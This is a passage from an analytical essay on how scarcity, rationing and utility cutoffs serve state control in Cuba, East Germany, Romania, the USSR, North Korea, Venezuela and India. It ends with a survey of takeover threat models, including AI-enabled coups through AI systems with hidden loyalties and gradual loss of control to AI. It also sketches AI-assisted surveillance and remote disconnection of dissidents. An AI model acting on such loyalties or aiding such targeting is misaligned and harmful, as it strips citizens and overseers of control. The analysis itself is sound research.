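Officers did not respond to every protest with force. During a night of protests in March, 14ymedio (2026) reported patrols at every third corner in one part of Havana, but they did not seem to plan to intervene. The police may have lacked the capacity to arrest so many people, or their superiors may have thought arrests would make the crowd angrier.

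The police response to ordinary crime gives a better hint of a limit. Insecurity was the largest category in the Observatory's detailed list every month from August to November, and in November the group reported that residents had to hold suspects themselves because the police were slow to arrive. A government short of fuel might well maintain its political policing and neglect burglary. But low pay and emigration could also explain the delays by leaving police stations short of staff, and nobody has compared response times before and after January.

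The weakest claim, that shortage makes control more expensive, is therefore plausible but unmeasured. The main evidence that shortage limited the state's reach is those slow responses to crime. The strongest claim had not been borne out by the beginning of December, when the government was still in power after eleven months of blockade. But the African armies Bellin describes decayed over much longer fiscal crises, so it may be too early to judge.

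The government has made some concessions. It began market reforms in June, legalised private fuel sales, promised to let Cubans abroad invest, and released thousands of prisoners. It did so while fuel was short and Washington was demanding changes, so the blockade probably contributed to these decisions. However, the economic measures also help the government get food and fuel, and Cubalex reports that at least 14 released political prisoners were back in prison by November.

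A woman named Caridad told elDiarioAR that she and a group of neighbours went to the local party headquarters to complain after more than 72 hours without electricity. The authorities restored power for a few hours. The residents gained something by protesting, but officials could cut the power again the same evening.

None of this is strong evidence about a state that relies heavily on AI, because the methods the monitors describe are patrols, summonses, guards outside houses and solitary confinement. Cuba is a test of how fuel scarcity affects that kind of coercion. At 10 watts per camera, the 1,090 megawatts available on 30 November could power 109 million cameras, but as in North Korea, the problem would be getting electricity to each street. Blackouts also deprive the authorities of some of the data from people's phones. Researchers might learn how much that loss matters if they could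 compare arrests in districts with longer and shorter blackouts.

### What the blockade does to civilians

The people least protected from Cuba's fuel shortage are mostly those with the least influence over the government. ACAPS's *Cuba Impact of the oil blockade on humanitarian needs* (2026) estimated in April that the crisis had affected about nine million people. Infobae's *El Observatorio Cubano de Conflictos registra presiones a reclusos* (2026) reports that about 2.5 million had interruptions to their water supply in October, and that officials attributed 88% of these interruptions to electrical problems. Families that have adapted to blackouts may still lose their water, because the pumps need electricity.

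Cuban hospitals had a backlog of more than 96,000 operations in May, including 11,000 for children, according to a statement by United Nations experts in Scoop's *United States Must End “Energy Starvation” Of Cuba*. The experts said that energy starvation "as a coercive tool" was incompatible with human rights norms. In June the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for the sanctions to end immediately. His office said that supplies of essential medicines were down to about 30% and that food production had reportedly fallen by 60% (OHCHR, 2026).

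In that statement, OHCHR said infant mortality had doubled to 9.9 deaths per 1,000 births since the fuel restrictions, but the blockade probably did not cause that increase. The Cuban Conflict Observatory dates the rise to 2025, before the restrictions began, and gives the earlier rate as 7.1. If its date is correct, the increase had other causes, though both sources could still be right that Cuban babies are in more danger.

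Hardship can also reduce the number of people who could protest by driving them to emigrate. Cuba had already lost around 10% of its population in recent years, according to government figures in Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026*. Those who leave escape the police, and many send money home, which helps their families survive without the state but also brings the country foreign currency.

### East Germany after the Soviet oil cut

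East Germany, whose Stasi secret police relied on people for surveillance, also needed foreign fuel. In 1981 the Soviet Union said it would cut its oil deliveries from about 19 million tonnes a year to 17 million. The East German leader, Erich Honecker, warned Moscow that the cut would destabilise his country.

A cut of about a tenth could justify the warning because East Germany refined much of the Soviet oil and sold the products to the West. These sales were its most useful source of hard currency, which it needed to pay its foreign debts. In 1982 Western banks also became reluctant to lend to communist governments, after Poland and Romania had failed to pay on time.

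East Germany responded by burning more brown coal, which freed oil products for export. The coal was dirty and hard to handle, and switching to it used money that factories needed for new equipment. West Germany backed a bank loan of 1 billion marks in 1983 and another of 950 million in 1984. By the end of 1984, East Germany had removed the automatic guns from its border fence. The two governments never published the loans and the removal of the guns as a formal exchange, but they are one of the clearest signs of a bargain in any of these cases. East Germans benefited from leverage held by a foreign lender.

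The Stasi grew despite the shortage, from about 75,000 full-time employees in 1980 to 91,000 in 1989. The government evidently prioritized funding its secret police.

The East German government still had enough fuel and ammunition to use force against its people when it fell in 1989. Hungary had opened its border with Austria, and tens of thousands of East Germans left that way. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, would not send troops to save Erich Honecker, the East German leader. On 9 October about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the large security force there let them pass.

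Debt may have influenced that decision. Later in October the chief planner, Gerhard Schürer, told the party leadership that just stopping the debt from growing would require cutting living standards by 25 to 30% the next year. A massacre would have made it much harder to borrow from West Germany. The oil cut had contributed to these financial problems, but so had years of borrowing and inefficient industry, and the collapse came eight years after the cut.

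### Romania's austerity

Romania's shortages in the 1980s came mostly from the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu's decision to repay all of the country's foreign debt, which was about $10 billion in 1981. He restricted imports and exported food and fuel that Romanians needed. The state rationed bread, sugar and cooking oil, and it cut heating and electricity so severely that people wore coats indoors.

In Emerson's terms, Ceaușescu was reducing his dependence on foreign banks in a way that harmed his subjects. He could do so because the Securitate, his secret police, made organised resistance very dangerous. In November 1987 thousands of workers in the city of Brașov marched against pay cuts and food shortages, then ransacked the party headquarters. Security forces regained control the same day, arrested about 300 people and later sent many of those convicted to live in other towns.

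Ceaușescu announced in April 1989 that Romania had repaid its debts, but he continued the austerity. In December a crowd in Timișoara tried to stop the eviction of a Hungarian pastor, László Tőkés, and the protest grew into a revolt. Soldiers and police shot protesters. After crowds in Bucharest turned on Ceaușescu, the defence minister died of a gunshot wound, the army changed sides, and Ceaușescu fled. More than 1,000 people died in the revolution, most of them after he fled.

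Shortages are more likely to have weakened Romanian soldiers' willingness to defend Ceaușescu than their ability to do so, since the army still had ammunition and many soldiers were conscripts whose families lived in cold flats and queued for food. But Romanians also knew by then that communist governments had fallen in several neighbouring countries within a few weeks. Without those examples, the soldiers might have behaved as the security forces did in Brașov, where people were just as hungry.

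### Soviet grain and oil

The Soviet Union once took grain from starving villages to sell abroad, but by the 1980s it was the world's largest grain importer. In some years it bought more than 40 million tonnes, partly to feed livestock, because the government had promised people more meat. It paid for much of this with money from oil and gas exports.

In January 1980, after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, President Carter tested its dependence on imported grain by blocking the sale of 17 million tonnes. Argentina and other suppliers charged the Soviets more but replaced most of the lost grain. President Reagan lifted the embargo the next year, partly to please American farmers. Grain had too many sellers for one country to create a chokepoint, unlike advanced chips, which only a few companies make.

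A fall in the price of oil did much more damage. The price roughly halved in 1986 after Saudi Arabia raised its output. The economist Yegor Gaidar, in *The Soviet Collapse* (2007), estimated that this cost the Soviet Union about $20 billion a year. The government could have stopped buying grain, raised food prices or cut military industry, but each choice would have angered people it feared, so it borrowed instead. When commercial banks stopped lending at the end of the decade, it had to ask Western governments for money.

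Gaidar argued that the Soviet government could not risk large-scale violence because it needed loans, and Western governments would not lend to a state that was shooting its citizens. If he was right, the Soviet case supports the claim that shortages can force a ruler to bargain. But Gaidar ran Russia's painful economic reforms in 1992, so he had reason to emphasise that the old system was already bankrupt.

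In *Armageddon Averted* (2001), the historian Stephen Kotkin gave more weight to Gorbachev's reforms. In his view, the Soviet system was decaying but could have lasted much longer if its leaders had not tried to make it more humane. The reforms allowed competitive elections and weakened the party that held the system together. The governments of Russia and the other republics then claimed control over their own laws and taxes, which made the central government's finances much worse. In this case, political collapse caused some of the shortage.

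The Soviet leadership also kept its means of coercion. In January 1991 Soviet forces killed 14 people in Vilnius, Lithuania. In August hardliners who wanted to stop the country from breaking up sent tanks into Moscow. The tanks had fuel, but the plotters never ordered a decisive attack, and some commanders would not have carried one out. Scarcity had discredited the government the plotters wanted to save, which may partly explain why so few people obeyed them.

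All three governments fell between 1989 and 1991, after Gorbachev changed Soviet policy. That change could explain much of what happened in each country, so the three are close to a single case. They also include only governments that fell. North Korea's rulers survived a famine in the 1990s that killed hundreds of thousands of people, and Cuba's government survived the loss of Soviet oil and subsidies after 1990, when the country's economy shrank by about a third.

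### Do sanctions restrain or unseat rulers?

Statistical studies can include the states that survived. Reed Wood's *A Hand upon the Throat of the Nation* (2008) compared countries between 1976 and 2001, using a five-point scale of repression based on reports by Amnesty International and the US State Department. A country scores higher when its government imprisons, tortures or kills more people for political reasons.

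Wood found that sanctions were associated with more repression, and that the association was stronger for United Nations sanctions than for United States sanctions. He reasoned that rulers under sanctions have less money to keep supporters loyal and face more discontent, so they rely more on force. *The Death and Life of State Repression* similarly found that sanctions do not end repression.

Rulers may also attract sanctions because they are becoming more repressive. A government about to crush an uprising may become more repressive the next year whether or not anyone sanctions it. Wood could control for conditions such as civil war and past repression, but outside governments also react to signs of trouble that do not appear in annual data.

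The same problem affects research on whether sanctions unseat rulers. Suppose there are 100 dictators, of whom 30 are in crisis and have a 20% chance of falling within a year, while the others have a 5% chance. Foreign governments sanction 20 of those in crisis and 10 of the others. If the sanctions have no effect at all, the results would be

$$\text{sanctioned: } \frac{20 \times 0.20 + 10 \times 0.05}{30} = 15\% \qquad \text{others: } \frac{10 \times 0.20 + 60 \times 0.05}{70} \approx 7\%$$

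Researchers can overestimate or underestimate how much sanctions raise a dictator's risk of falling. A careless researcher would wrongly conclude that sanctions double it. But if the most vulnerable rulers give in to the threat of sanctions, the rulers who are sanctioned are the ones best able to withstand them, and the effect can look smaller than it is.

Abel Escribà-Folch and Joseph Wright (2010) tried to correct for this in *Dealing with Tyranny*, which covers authoritarian rulers from 1960 to 1997. They modelled both which rulers were likely to face sanctions and how long rulers stayed in power. The correction depends on how well the model predicts who gets sanctioned, but it is better than comparing sanctioned and unsanctioned rulers directly.

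Escribà-Folch and Wright found that sanctions made personalist dictators more likely to lose power. These rulers control appointments and policy themselves, without a party or army strong enough to limit them. Sanctions had little effect on the survival of leaders in single-party and military regimes. Escribà-Folch and Wright attribute the difference to how each kind of ruler buys support. A personalist dictator often relies on foreign aid and trade taxes to pay a small group of followers, and sanctions reduce both. A ruling party can more easily collect other taxes and move money to its supporters and police.

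On this evidence, Cuba's ruling party would be hard to bring down. It has members in every town and workplace, and it has survived more than six decades of American sanctions. But the current blockade is much more severe than most sanctions in the data, so past averages may understate its effect. A ruler's fall is also a poor measure of freedom. Sanctions made personalist dictators more likely to lose office in a coup, but the officers who replace them may keep the same prisons and informers.

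### Food prices and unrest

Food shortages have a similar selection problem, because bad government can cause both hunger and protest. Cullen Hendrix and Stephan Haggard (2015) reduced this problem in *Global Food Prices, Regime Type, and Urban Unrest in the Developing World* by using world food prices. Unrest in Dakar or Dhaka has little effect on the world price of wheat, so if protests there rise with that price, they are unlikely to have caused the increase.

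Hendrix and Haggard studied counts of protests and riots in 55 large cities in 49 African and Asian countries between 1961 and 2010. Higher world food prices were associated with more unrest in democracies, but not in autocracies. One reason is that protest is less dangerous in a democracy. Hendrix and Haggard also argue that autocrats tend to keep food cheap in cities, often at farmers' expense, because a crowd in the capital threatens them more than discontent in villages.

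A ruler facing a shortage can let prices rise if fear of the police keeps people at home, as long as he pays his enforcers. But if cheap bread keeps them at home, he needs money or grain to continue the subsidy, and unrest may increase when he has neither. The study's average for autocracies can't distinguish between the two explanations. News reports also record fewer protests where the government controls the press, which could hide part of the effect.

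Cuba's protests in the first half of 2026 suggest that an autocracy loses some protection when it can no longer supply its capital. Almost two thirds of the protests Cubalex recorded were in Havana, where only about a fifth of Cubans live. Some of that difference may come from better reporting in the capital, but Havana had also long had shorter blackouts than the provinces, and it lost that advantage in May.

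## Rations and utilities as instruments of control

When Cuba's officials spared Havana the longest blackouts, they were choosing who went short. Officials who can make that choice can also use it to reward and punish people. When food or electricity is scarce, people have to stay on good terms with whoever distributes it, so a shortage can make the distributor more powerful even as it makes the country poorer.

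To turn a shortage into obedience, a ruler has to

1. gain control of the supply, for instance by importing the grain or running the power grid,
2. register the people who receive it,
3. attach conditions, such as turning up for work or voting,
4. find out who breaks them,
5. stop supplying those people, and
6. close off alternatives such as markets and charities.

A simple formula connects these steps. Each month, a household that breaks a condition can expect to lose

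$$(p - e) \times r \times (m - c)$$

where $r$ is the number of kilos the ration actually delivers, $c$ is its price per kilo and $m$ is the price elsewhere. The chance that officials cut off a household that breaks a condition is $p$, and the chance that an obedient household gets nothing anyway is $e$. Suppose a ration of 30 kilos costs 10 cents a kilo and the market charges a dollar. If $p$ is 60% and $e$ is 10%, the expected loss is 0.5 × 30 × $0.90, or $13.50 a month.

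Scarcity can raise or lower this figure. If the market runs short, $m$ rises and the threat becomes more serious. If the state's own warehouses run short, $r$ falls and $e$ rises, because officials can't supply even the people who obey. A ruler therefore gains from scarcity only if it hurts other suppliers more than it hurts him.

### North Korea's rations

North Korea's public distribution system was once close to the ruler's ideal. *Famine in North Korea* (Haggard and Noland, 2007) describes how the state suppressed private grain trade and sold rations at nominal prices to 60–70% of the population. The amount depended on a person's job and age. At the start of the 1990s, a heavy labourer was entitled to 800 grams of grain a day, an office worker to 600, a primary school pupil to 400 and an elderly or disabled person to 300. Most people's ration in Pyongyang was 60% rice and 40% maize, while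 elsewhere only 30% was rice.

Each distribution centre served 1,500 to 3,000 families in a set area, so someone who left home without permission would also have lost access to their ration. The ruling party sorted families by political reliability into 51 groups and considered 29 of them hostile. A family's group didn't directly set its ration, but it influenced schooling, jobs and permission to live in Pyongyang.

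Households in the system collected their rations every two weeks and so had little in store. Farmers on cooperatives received a year's grain after the harvest. Officials could cut a city family's food just by stopping the next delivery, but to cut a farmer's they had to find grain he already had.

In 1992 rice cost 0.08 won a kilo through the system and 25 won on the market, where one kilo took about 35% of an average month's wage. After two cuts of 10%, an office worker's ration was about 490 grams a day, or nearly 15 kilos a month. Replacing it with rice from the market would have cost roughly 360 won, which was five months' wages. (Much of the ration was maize, so the true figure was probably lower.)

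North Korea's food supply failed in the 1990s. Soviet aid had ended after 1987, farms lacked fertiliser and fuel, and floods in 1995 worsened the shortage. Researchers from Johns Hopkins University interviewed 440 refugees in 1998, who reported average rations of 150 grams a day in 1994 and 30 in 1997. An adult needs around 450 grams of grain a day to get 1,600 calories. The refugees were not a random sample and probably came from some of the worst-hit places, but the government itself admitted in June 1997 that rations had fallen as low as 100 to 200 grams. Haggard and Noland estimate that the famine killed between 600,000 and 1 million people, or 3 to 5% of the population.

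Scarcity raised the value of each kilo of food, but rations shrank so much that their total value fell. By mid-1997 a kilo of rice cost 80 to 90 won on the black market. Replacing a ration of 30 grams a day would have cost about 76 won a month, when monthly pay ranged from 100 to 350 won. Replacing a lost ration had once cost five months' wages and now cost less than one month's. In the worst-hit towns, obedient families were getting almost nothing too, so $e$ was close to one and obedience no longer secured food.

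The government could still choose who got what remained. In November 1997 it allocated 9.9 kilos per person to Pyongyang's ration holders and 5.6 to those in the east coast province of Kangwŏn. It also insisted that foreign food aid come through a west coast port, although the north-east was starving. The aid official Andrew Natsios called the government's treatment of the north-east "triage". Haggard and Noland think much of the evidence for a deliberate choice is circumstantial, because the railways had also broken down. From April to August 1998, the government allocated no rations to any province.

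People survived by finding food elsewhere. In interviews by a South Korean Buddhist group, 57% of refugees said their families had foraged or eaten inferior foods, 46% had bartered and nearly 45% had sold possessions. Controls on domestic travel broke down as people searched for food, and officials improvised detention centres for those they caught. In later interviews, more than 92% said they had traded. That figure is inflated because traders were more likely to become refugees, but one refugee also explained it by saying that "those who could not trade are long dead".

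Markets weakened the state's control over daily life but did not bring down the government, which still had its army, informers and political prison camps holding around 200,000 people. Hunger may also have left people too weak or too busy to organise. The famine therefore supports the view that a state can control people by withholding rations only while it has rations to withhold, but a ruler who loses this means of control may have others.

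A ruler who has lost control over food can try to regain it. In 2002 North Korea's government began paying farmers about 80% of the market price for grain, up from a lower rate, partly to draw food back into state channels. When harvests and aid improved, it revived rationing and banned private trade in grain. Nautilus Institute's *A U-Turn on Reforms Could Starve North Korea* reports that favoured state employees got better access to food than the vulnerable people whom aid agencies were trying to reach. HRNK's *Is There a Famine in North Korea* (2025), from a human rights group in Washington, describes a newer version of the same policy, in which the government opens state food shops and suppresses private markets, so officials evidently still value control over food.

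### Venezuela's food boxes and fatherland card

Venezuela's government distributes subsidised food boxes through local committees known as CLAP. According to the European Union's asylum agency, EUAA, people need a "fatherland card" to get a box. A university survey of 11,352 households found that 81.7% received the boxes in 2025. The share was 87% among households in extreme poverty and 63% among those that were not poor.

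The card carries a QR code and gives access to the Patria System, an online benefits platform. *Watch the Watchers* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's DFRLab and a Venezuelan partner, explains that users must keep updating their details and answering surveys to stay eligible. They report who lives with them, and the system records whom they exchange bank transfers with and who has treated them in clinics. Officials can therefore map the connections of people who never signed up. The platform's web domain belongs to the ruling party, not to a state agency.

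The Chinese company ZTE built much of this system. A Reuters investigation, reprinted by the Taipei Times (2018), reports that Venezuela hired ZTE in 2017 to build the card's database as part of a $70 million "national security" effort. The state telecommunications company Cantv manages the database, according to Privacy International's *Venezuela hires Chinese telco ZTE to implement ID database*. Daquin, a former adviser, told Reuters that the officials who first looked into such a card in China in 2008 "were looking to have citizen control". He said intelligence agents detained and beat him after he raised concerns.

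The clearest political condition concerns voting. On election days, ruling party staff scan voters' cards at party kiosks called "red points" near polling stations. If someone on benefits hasn't appeared by mid-morning, the party can phone and tell them to vote. DFRLab says that people who voted may receive a bonus and that those who abstained may lose benefits, but it doesn't count how many have lost them. The scan can't reveal how anyone voted, but when the red points began in 2018, a rumour spread that it could, and some people felt more pressure to vote for the government.

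There is also evidence that the food boxes reach families who do not support the government. A man who distributes them told the Miami Herald that "only a handful" of the 600 recipients in his community supported it. This is one man's estimate, but it fits the survey, because a programme that reaches four fifths of all households must include many opponents. Wide coverage can still help a ruler, because he can threaten to take boxes away only from people who receive them. Slater, Albertus and Fenner's concept of coercive distribution works this way.

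The food boxes have not secured reliable support for the government. DFRLab describes the 2024 presidential election as stolen. If that is right, millions of people took the food and still voted against the government, which they could do because the party could check turnout but not votes. After that election, the government added a function to another app, VenApp, for reporting protests and opposition organisers. DFRLab reports that the wider surveillance system was still working under Delcy Rodríguez in March 2026, after American forces had removed Nicolás Maduro.

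### How a fingerprint check cut off the wrong people

A state can also deprive people of food by mistake. India's ration shops sell cheap grain to the poor, and dealers have often diverted it to the open market. To stop this, the state of Jharkhand required people to link their ration accounts to Aadhaar, India's biometric identity number, and to scan a fingerprint at each purchase.

Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2020), in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, worked with the state to randomise the order in which 132 sub-districts introduced identity scans for rations. They then compared official deliveries with what a panel of 3,840 beneficiaries said they had received. At first the scans didn't reduce diversion, but they raised the chance that a household would get nothing in a given month by 2.4 percentage points, equivalent to nearly 300,000 people. This estimate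 is imprecise. Most of the harm fell on the 23% of households that had not linked their accounts beforehand, whose chance of getting nothing rose from about 20% to 30%. These households tended to be poorer and less educated.

In July 2017 Jharkhand began reducing each shop's deliveries by the amount of grain it should still have had in stock according to the digital records. Many dealers no longer had that grain. In areas where records went back eleven months, the value of deliveries fell by 37%, and beneficiaries bore about a third of that loss. Across both stages, between 1.5 and 2 million people lost their benefits at some point.

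Muralidharan and colleagues blame most of the exclusion on how the state managed the change. Shops had no effective way to serve customers whose scans failed, and the state made dealers account for grain that had gone missing months before. They estimate that writing off the missing grain would have reduced diversion without hurting beneficiaries. The economist Jean Drèze and his co-authors call that summary misleading. *Balancing corruption and exclusion* argues that the crackdown on dealers was brief and doesn't overturn their verdict of "pain without gain". A related survey, reported by The Wire, found that close to 88% of the ration cards Jharkhand cancelled between 2016 and 2018 had belonged to genuine households.

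These exclusions resulted from missing paperwork and dealers' empty storerooms, so they are not evidence of political coercion. But the same errors would weaken a ruler's threat to withhold rations from people who defy him. Suppose he cuts off 90% of defiant households. If obedient households always got their food, defiance would raise the risk of going without by 90 percentage points. If obedient households had the 30% failure rate of Jharkhand's unlinked households, defiance would raise the risk by only 60 points.

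### Free kitchens and food trucks in Cuba

Cuba's state food supply had become unreliable by November 2026, during the fuel blockade. Infobae reports that at the start of that month, officials in several areas were still handing out September's food parcels. In Santiago de Cuba, getting a place at a state canteen for vulnerable people could take years. The average state wage was slightly over $9 a month, while one estimate put the cost of a basic food basket at about $14.

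Opposition activists in and around Santiago had begun serving free meals. Yoel Alejandro Pérez Serrano ran one such project in Guamuta, part of El Cobre. It provided at least one meal a day from Monday to Friday to elderly people, malnourished children and others. According to 14ymedio's *El Cobre sale a la calle para exigir la libertad*, the project had support from the Patriotic Union of Cuba (UNPACU), an opposition group, and from a coalition of exiles.

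Police and special troops arrested Pérez at home around 6 a.m. on 7 November. José Daniel Ferrer, UNPACU's founder, who was speaking from Miami and relying on what people in El Cobre told him, said they also took the food and cooking pots. Videos show residents, including mothers with children, banging pots and marching to demand Pérez's release. Infobae's *Vecinos protestaron tras arresto de un opositor cubano que ayuda a familias* (2026) adds that police reportedly detained his wife and beat other women at the house, but notes that nobody had independently verified this.

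Food trucks reached a Cuban town after a protest, according to independent journalists cited in The Rio Times' *Food Trucks Reach Cuban Town After Protest* (2026). The timing doesn't prove why the trucks came, but if officials sent them to calm people down, they may have done something similar before. *El Cobre*, from the opposition outlet CubaNet, reported that two trucks arrived to contain a protest in Santiago in March 2024, when a crowd was shouting for electricity and food.

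Police had tried to stop another kitchen in October. Martí Noticias' *Ferrer acusa a la Seguridad del Estado de hostigar a activista* reports that more than 300 people had gathered for food at the home of Maikel Mediaceja, a former political prisoner, and that neighbours prevented his arrest. Officers came back at noon and said he had no legal permission to give out food. Ferrer is again the source, and the American government funds Martí Noticias.

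By late November the police were holding Pérez, Mediaceja and a third kitchen activist, Zulma López. The arrests fit the last step on the list, closing off alternatives, because a family that eats at an opposition kitchen has less to fear from losing a state parcel. A simpler possible explanation is that the police wanted to punish opponents regardless of their kitchen work. All three belonged to a project linked to UNPACU, and Cubalex counted 177 incidents against 43 UNPACU members during 2026. Telling these motives apart would require knowing whether the police leave similar kitchens alone when the organisers have no political ties. The authorities had not publicly explained the charges against Pérez when he was arrested.

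### What AI could add

Most of the technology in these cases is ordinary database software. Venezuela's Patria System already exchanges records with the national transport and social security institutes, which requires no AI. Machine learning could help match inconsistent records, for example by recognising two spellings of one person's name or matching a protester's face to a card photograph. DFRLab considers it uncertain how far Venezuela uses face recognition, so a system that identifies protesters by face and automatically cancels their food boxes is a projection.

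The use of AI to find informal suppliers is also mostly a projection. Banks already use software to look for accounts that receive many small payments from strangers, and a government with access to bank transfers could look for unlicensed food sellers in the same way. Phone locations might reveal a house that hundreds of people visit at noon, but a neighbour could report that house without this data. Sellers who take cash and leave their phones at home would be harder to find.

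Cards already allow a state to cut off one person's benefits. Utilities have been harder to use this way. An engineer can switch off a whole district from a control room, but the power company used to have to send someone to the meter to disconnect a single flat. Many power companies can now switch off a meter remotely when a customer doesn't pay. A ruler could use these meters against dissidents, and could also cut power to flats while keeping a street camera on the same line running. Water is harder to cut off one home at a time, because most homes have no valve that an official can close remotely.

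A system that cut people off automatically would also punish some families by mistake, because it would raise false alarms just as police software does. Officials could restore those families' supplies after complaints, but they would need staff to hear the complaints, including some from people they had blacklisted on purpose.

### Markets, bribes, aid and anger

Rationing helps create a black market that competes with it. When the official price is far below the market price, everyone who handles the goods has a reason to steal them. In India, an estimated 42% of ration grain leaked from the system in 2011–12. A family that loses its ration can buy some of the stolen food, though at a much higher price.

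Officials can also sell exemptions. If a local distributor will restore a blacklisted family's rations for a small bribe, the bribe is the family's only punishment for defiance. Digital records make this riskier for the distributor, but they don't stop him from handing over a sack of grain off the books. In Jharkhand, people signed by fingerprint for more grain than they received, which left dealers with grain to sell.

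Outside aid can weaken or strengthen a ruler's control, depending on who hands it out. Money from relatives abroad gives a family another way to get food, while food that passes through the government refills the government's warehouses. Haggard and Noland estimate that 30% or more of the aid to North Korea may have gone to the military and political elite, other undeserving groups and the market. In 1999 the government cut its commercial grain imports below 200,000 tonnes and bought 40 fighter jets from Kazakhstan. Even so, the stolen grain that reached the market presumably lowered prices.

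People may also get angry enough to make the authorities back down. Jharkhand had to pause its crackdown on dealers after four months because both dealers and beneficiaries hated it. Its government was elected and had to care about that, but even the police in Santiago retreated, at least for a morning, when the neighbours came out to support Mediaceja.

Punishing individuals instead of districts could make such anger more or less dangerous to a ruler. Officials can blame a general blackout on a broken power plant or a foreign blockade, but if only one flat loses power, the neighbours can guess why. However, those neighbours still have electricity and could lose it by helping. The people at Mediaceja's house, by contrast, had a shared reason to stand in the way because they all risked losing the same meal.

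## Whether automation would end rulers' dependence on people

Rulers have always needed other people to grow their food, mine their coal and arrest their opponents. Several writers on AI argue that machines could end this need, and that ordinary people would then lose much of their influence over how they are ruled. In outline, the argument is that

1. rulers need people's work, taxes and obedience, which gives people some bargaining power,
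2. AI and robots could supply all three, and
3. rulers would then have less reason to bargain.

Rulers' dependence on people's work has never guaranteed those people bargaining power. Soviet leaders badly needed grain and still let the villages that grew it starve. Automation would therefore remove a protection that was sometimes strong, as it was for Iran's oil workers in 1978, and sometimes almost worthless.

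Automation may also end rulers' need for people's work, taxes and obedience at different times. A government could fund itself with taxes from AI companies while still relying on human soldiers, or it could use robot police while still relying on people to grow its food.

### Four versions of the argument

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare AI to oil and argue that governments and companies will lose their incentive to invest in people once AI can do people's jobs. They think powerful organisations look after people because people bring in taxes or profits and can affect who stays in power. A government that taxes engineers gains from building schools, but one that gets its revenue from AI companies sees no return on that spending. Although many parents would still want a human teacher for their children, Drago and Laine argue that this wouldn't give anyone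 a reason to fund the school.

Drago and Laine expect AI to reduce rulers' dependence on people more than oil does. Oil runs out and takes some people to extract, so oil states have a reason to develop other industries. AI would keep improving, and with robots it could also replace soldiers and officials. Drago and Laine suggest tracking where governments get their revenue. Corporate taxes provided 11.5% of the average OECD government's revenue in 2022, while oil provides about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. They would take a rise in the corporate tax share towards these oil shares as a sign that AI had begun to cause its own resource curse. But Norway is a democracy despite its oil revenue, so the source of a government's revenue isn't the only thing that matters.

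In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a slower process that nobody has to plan. They think states serve people's interests partly because of elections, but perhaps more because people do the state's work. Clerks and judges use discretion, soldiers can refuse orders, and most taxpayers pay without anyone forcing them. AI systems might do the state's work faster or more cheaply, and a state that refused to use them could fall behind its rivals. Elections might continue, but would have less and less effect on what the state did. Kulveit and colleagues expect similar changes in the economy and culture, and think each would make the others harder to resist.

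Ben Garfinkel, who works on AI governance, begins by asking why elites accepted democracy, drawing on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. In farming societies, most wealth was land, which voters could easily divide among themselves, so landowners had good reason to fear elections. Factory owners had less to fear, because a factory is harder to divide and they could threaten to build the next one abroad. They also benefited from educated workers. Industry also brought people together in cities and gave many of them military training, which made it more dangerous to refuse their demands.

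Automation could reverse this. Strikes would become far less effective, and the rich would gain nothing from other people's schooling. The rich might also have more to fear from voters, because a population living on welfare could demand a much larger share of their wealth. Garfinkel adds that democracy has been common for only about 200 of the 5,000 years since the first states. He admits that theories about democracy's rise are hard to confirm and that his leaves out culture.

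Forethought, a research organisation, is more concerned about a deliberate seizure of power. Its report *AI-enabled coups* (2025) starts from the fact that a coup normally needs many collaborators. A head of state could do without them if AI systems loyal only to him ran the army and the civil service. The head of an AI company could build a hidden loyalty into systems that the army would later deploy. A small group could keep the most capable AI for itself and use it to plan, hack and design weapons.

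A coup like this requires much less automation than the other scenarios. The plotters have to replace soldiers and officials, but farmers and miners can keep working for whoever wins. The new rulers would still depend on those workers, just as a general does after an ordinary coup. Drago, Laine and Garfinkel mainly describe a world in which AI does most paid work. Kulveit and colleagues think the problem starts earlier, and that control could pass to AI systems instead of a small group of people.

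### Desk work and repair work

AI has advanced much further in office and research work than in physical work. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reports that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code, and that his attempts to automate his own job have failed. He uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that can do the work humans can do at a competitive cost.

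Suppose a transformer in a substation catches fire. Software can detect the fault, reroute power around it and order a replacement. A crew then has to make the site safe, drain the oil, remove the old transformer, which may weigh over 100 tonnes, install the new one, and reconnect and test it. If the foundation has cracked or a bolt has rusted solid, the crew has to work out what to do on the spot.

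The table gives a rough picture of four industries that rulers rely on. The figures are rounded and date from 2019 to 2025, so the machine counts are probably too low for 2026.

| Industry | People employed | Automation in use | Work that still needs people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | About a quarter of the world's workers, but little over 1% of American workers | About 400,000 farm drones from the Chinese company DJI, tens of thousands of milking robots, self-steering tractors | Picking soft fruit, treating sick animals, repairs |
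| Electricity grids | More than 100,000 line workers in the United States | Remote switches, inspection drones | Replacing transformers, rebuilding lines after storms |
| Mining | About 20 million worldwide | More than 2,000 driverless haul trucks | Maintenance, most underground work |
| Chip making | More than 80,000 at TSMC alone | Overhead carriers that move wafers between machines | Installing, adjusting and repairing the machines |

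Even heavily automated sites still need people. In the Pilbara, an iron-ore region of Western Australia, driverless trucks carry ore and driverless trains take it to port, while controllers supervise them from Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away. The mines need fewer drivers but still need mechanics. *The Agentic Economy* (Gondauri and Batiashvili, 2026) counts factory robots, which numbered about 4.7 million in 2024, as lasting physical capacity instead of autonomous agents, and notes that robots stop, fail, use energy and need maintenance.

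Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, distinguishes three stages of automation in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She asks how much an industry's output would fall if all its people vanished, and notes that in every major industry the answer has always been 100%. American farms employ a tiny share of the country's workers, but without them the combine harvesters would not run. She calls an industry "adequate" once its machines can produce anything at all on their own, and thinks AI research is close to this point. An industry reaches "parity" when losing the machines would reduce output more than losing the people. At "supremacy", removing the people would raise output, as it already does in chess.

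The share of tasks that machines perform is a poor guide to a ruler's dependence on people. If people do only 5% of the work on a power grid but the grid fails without that work, the ruler needs those people as much as before.

### Are robots held back by their brains or their bodies?

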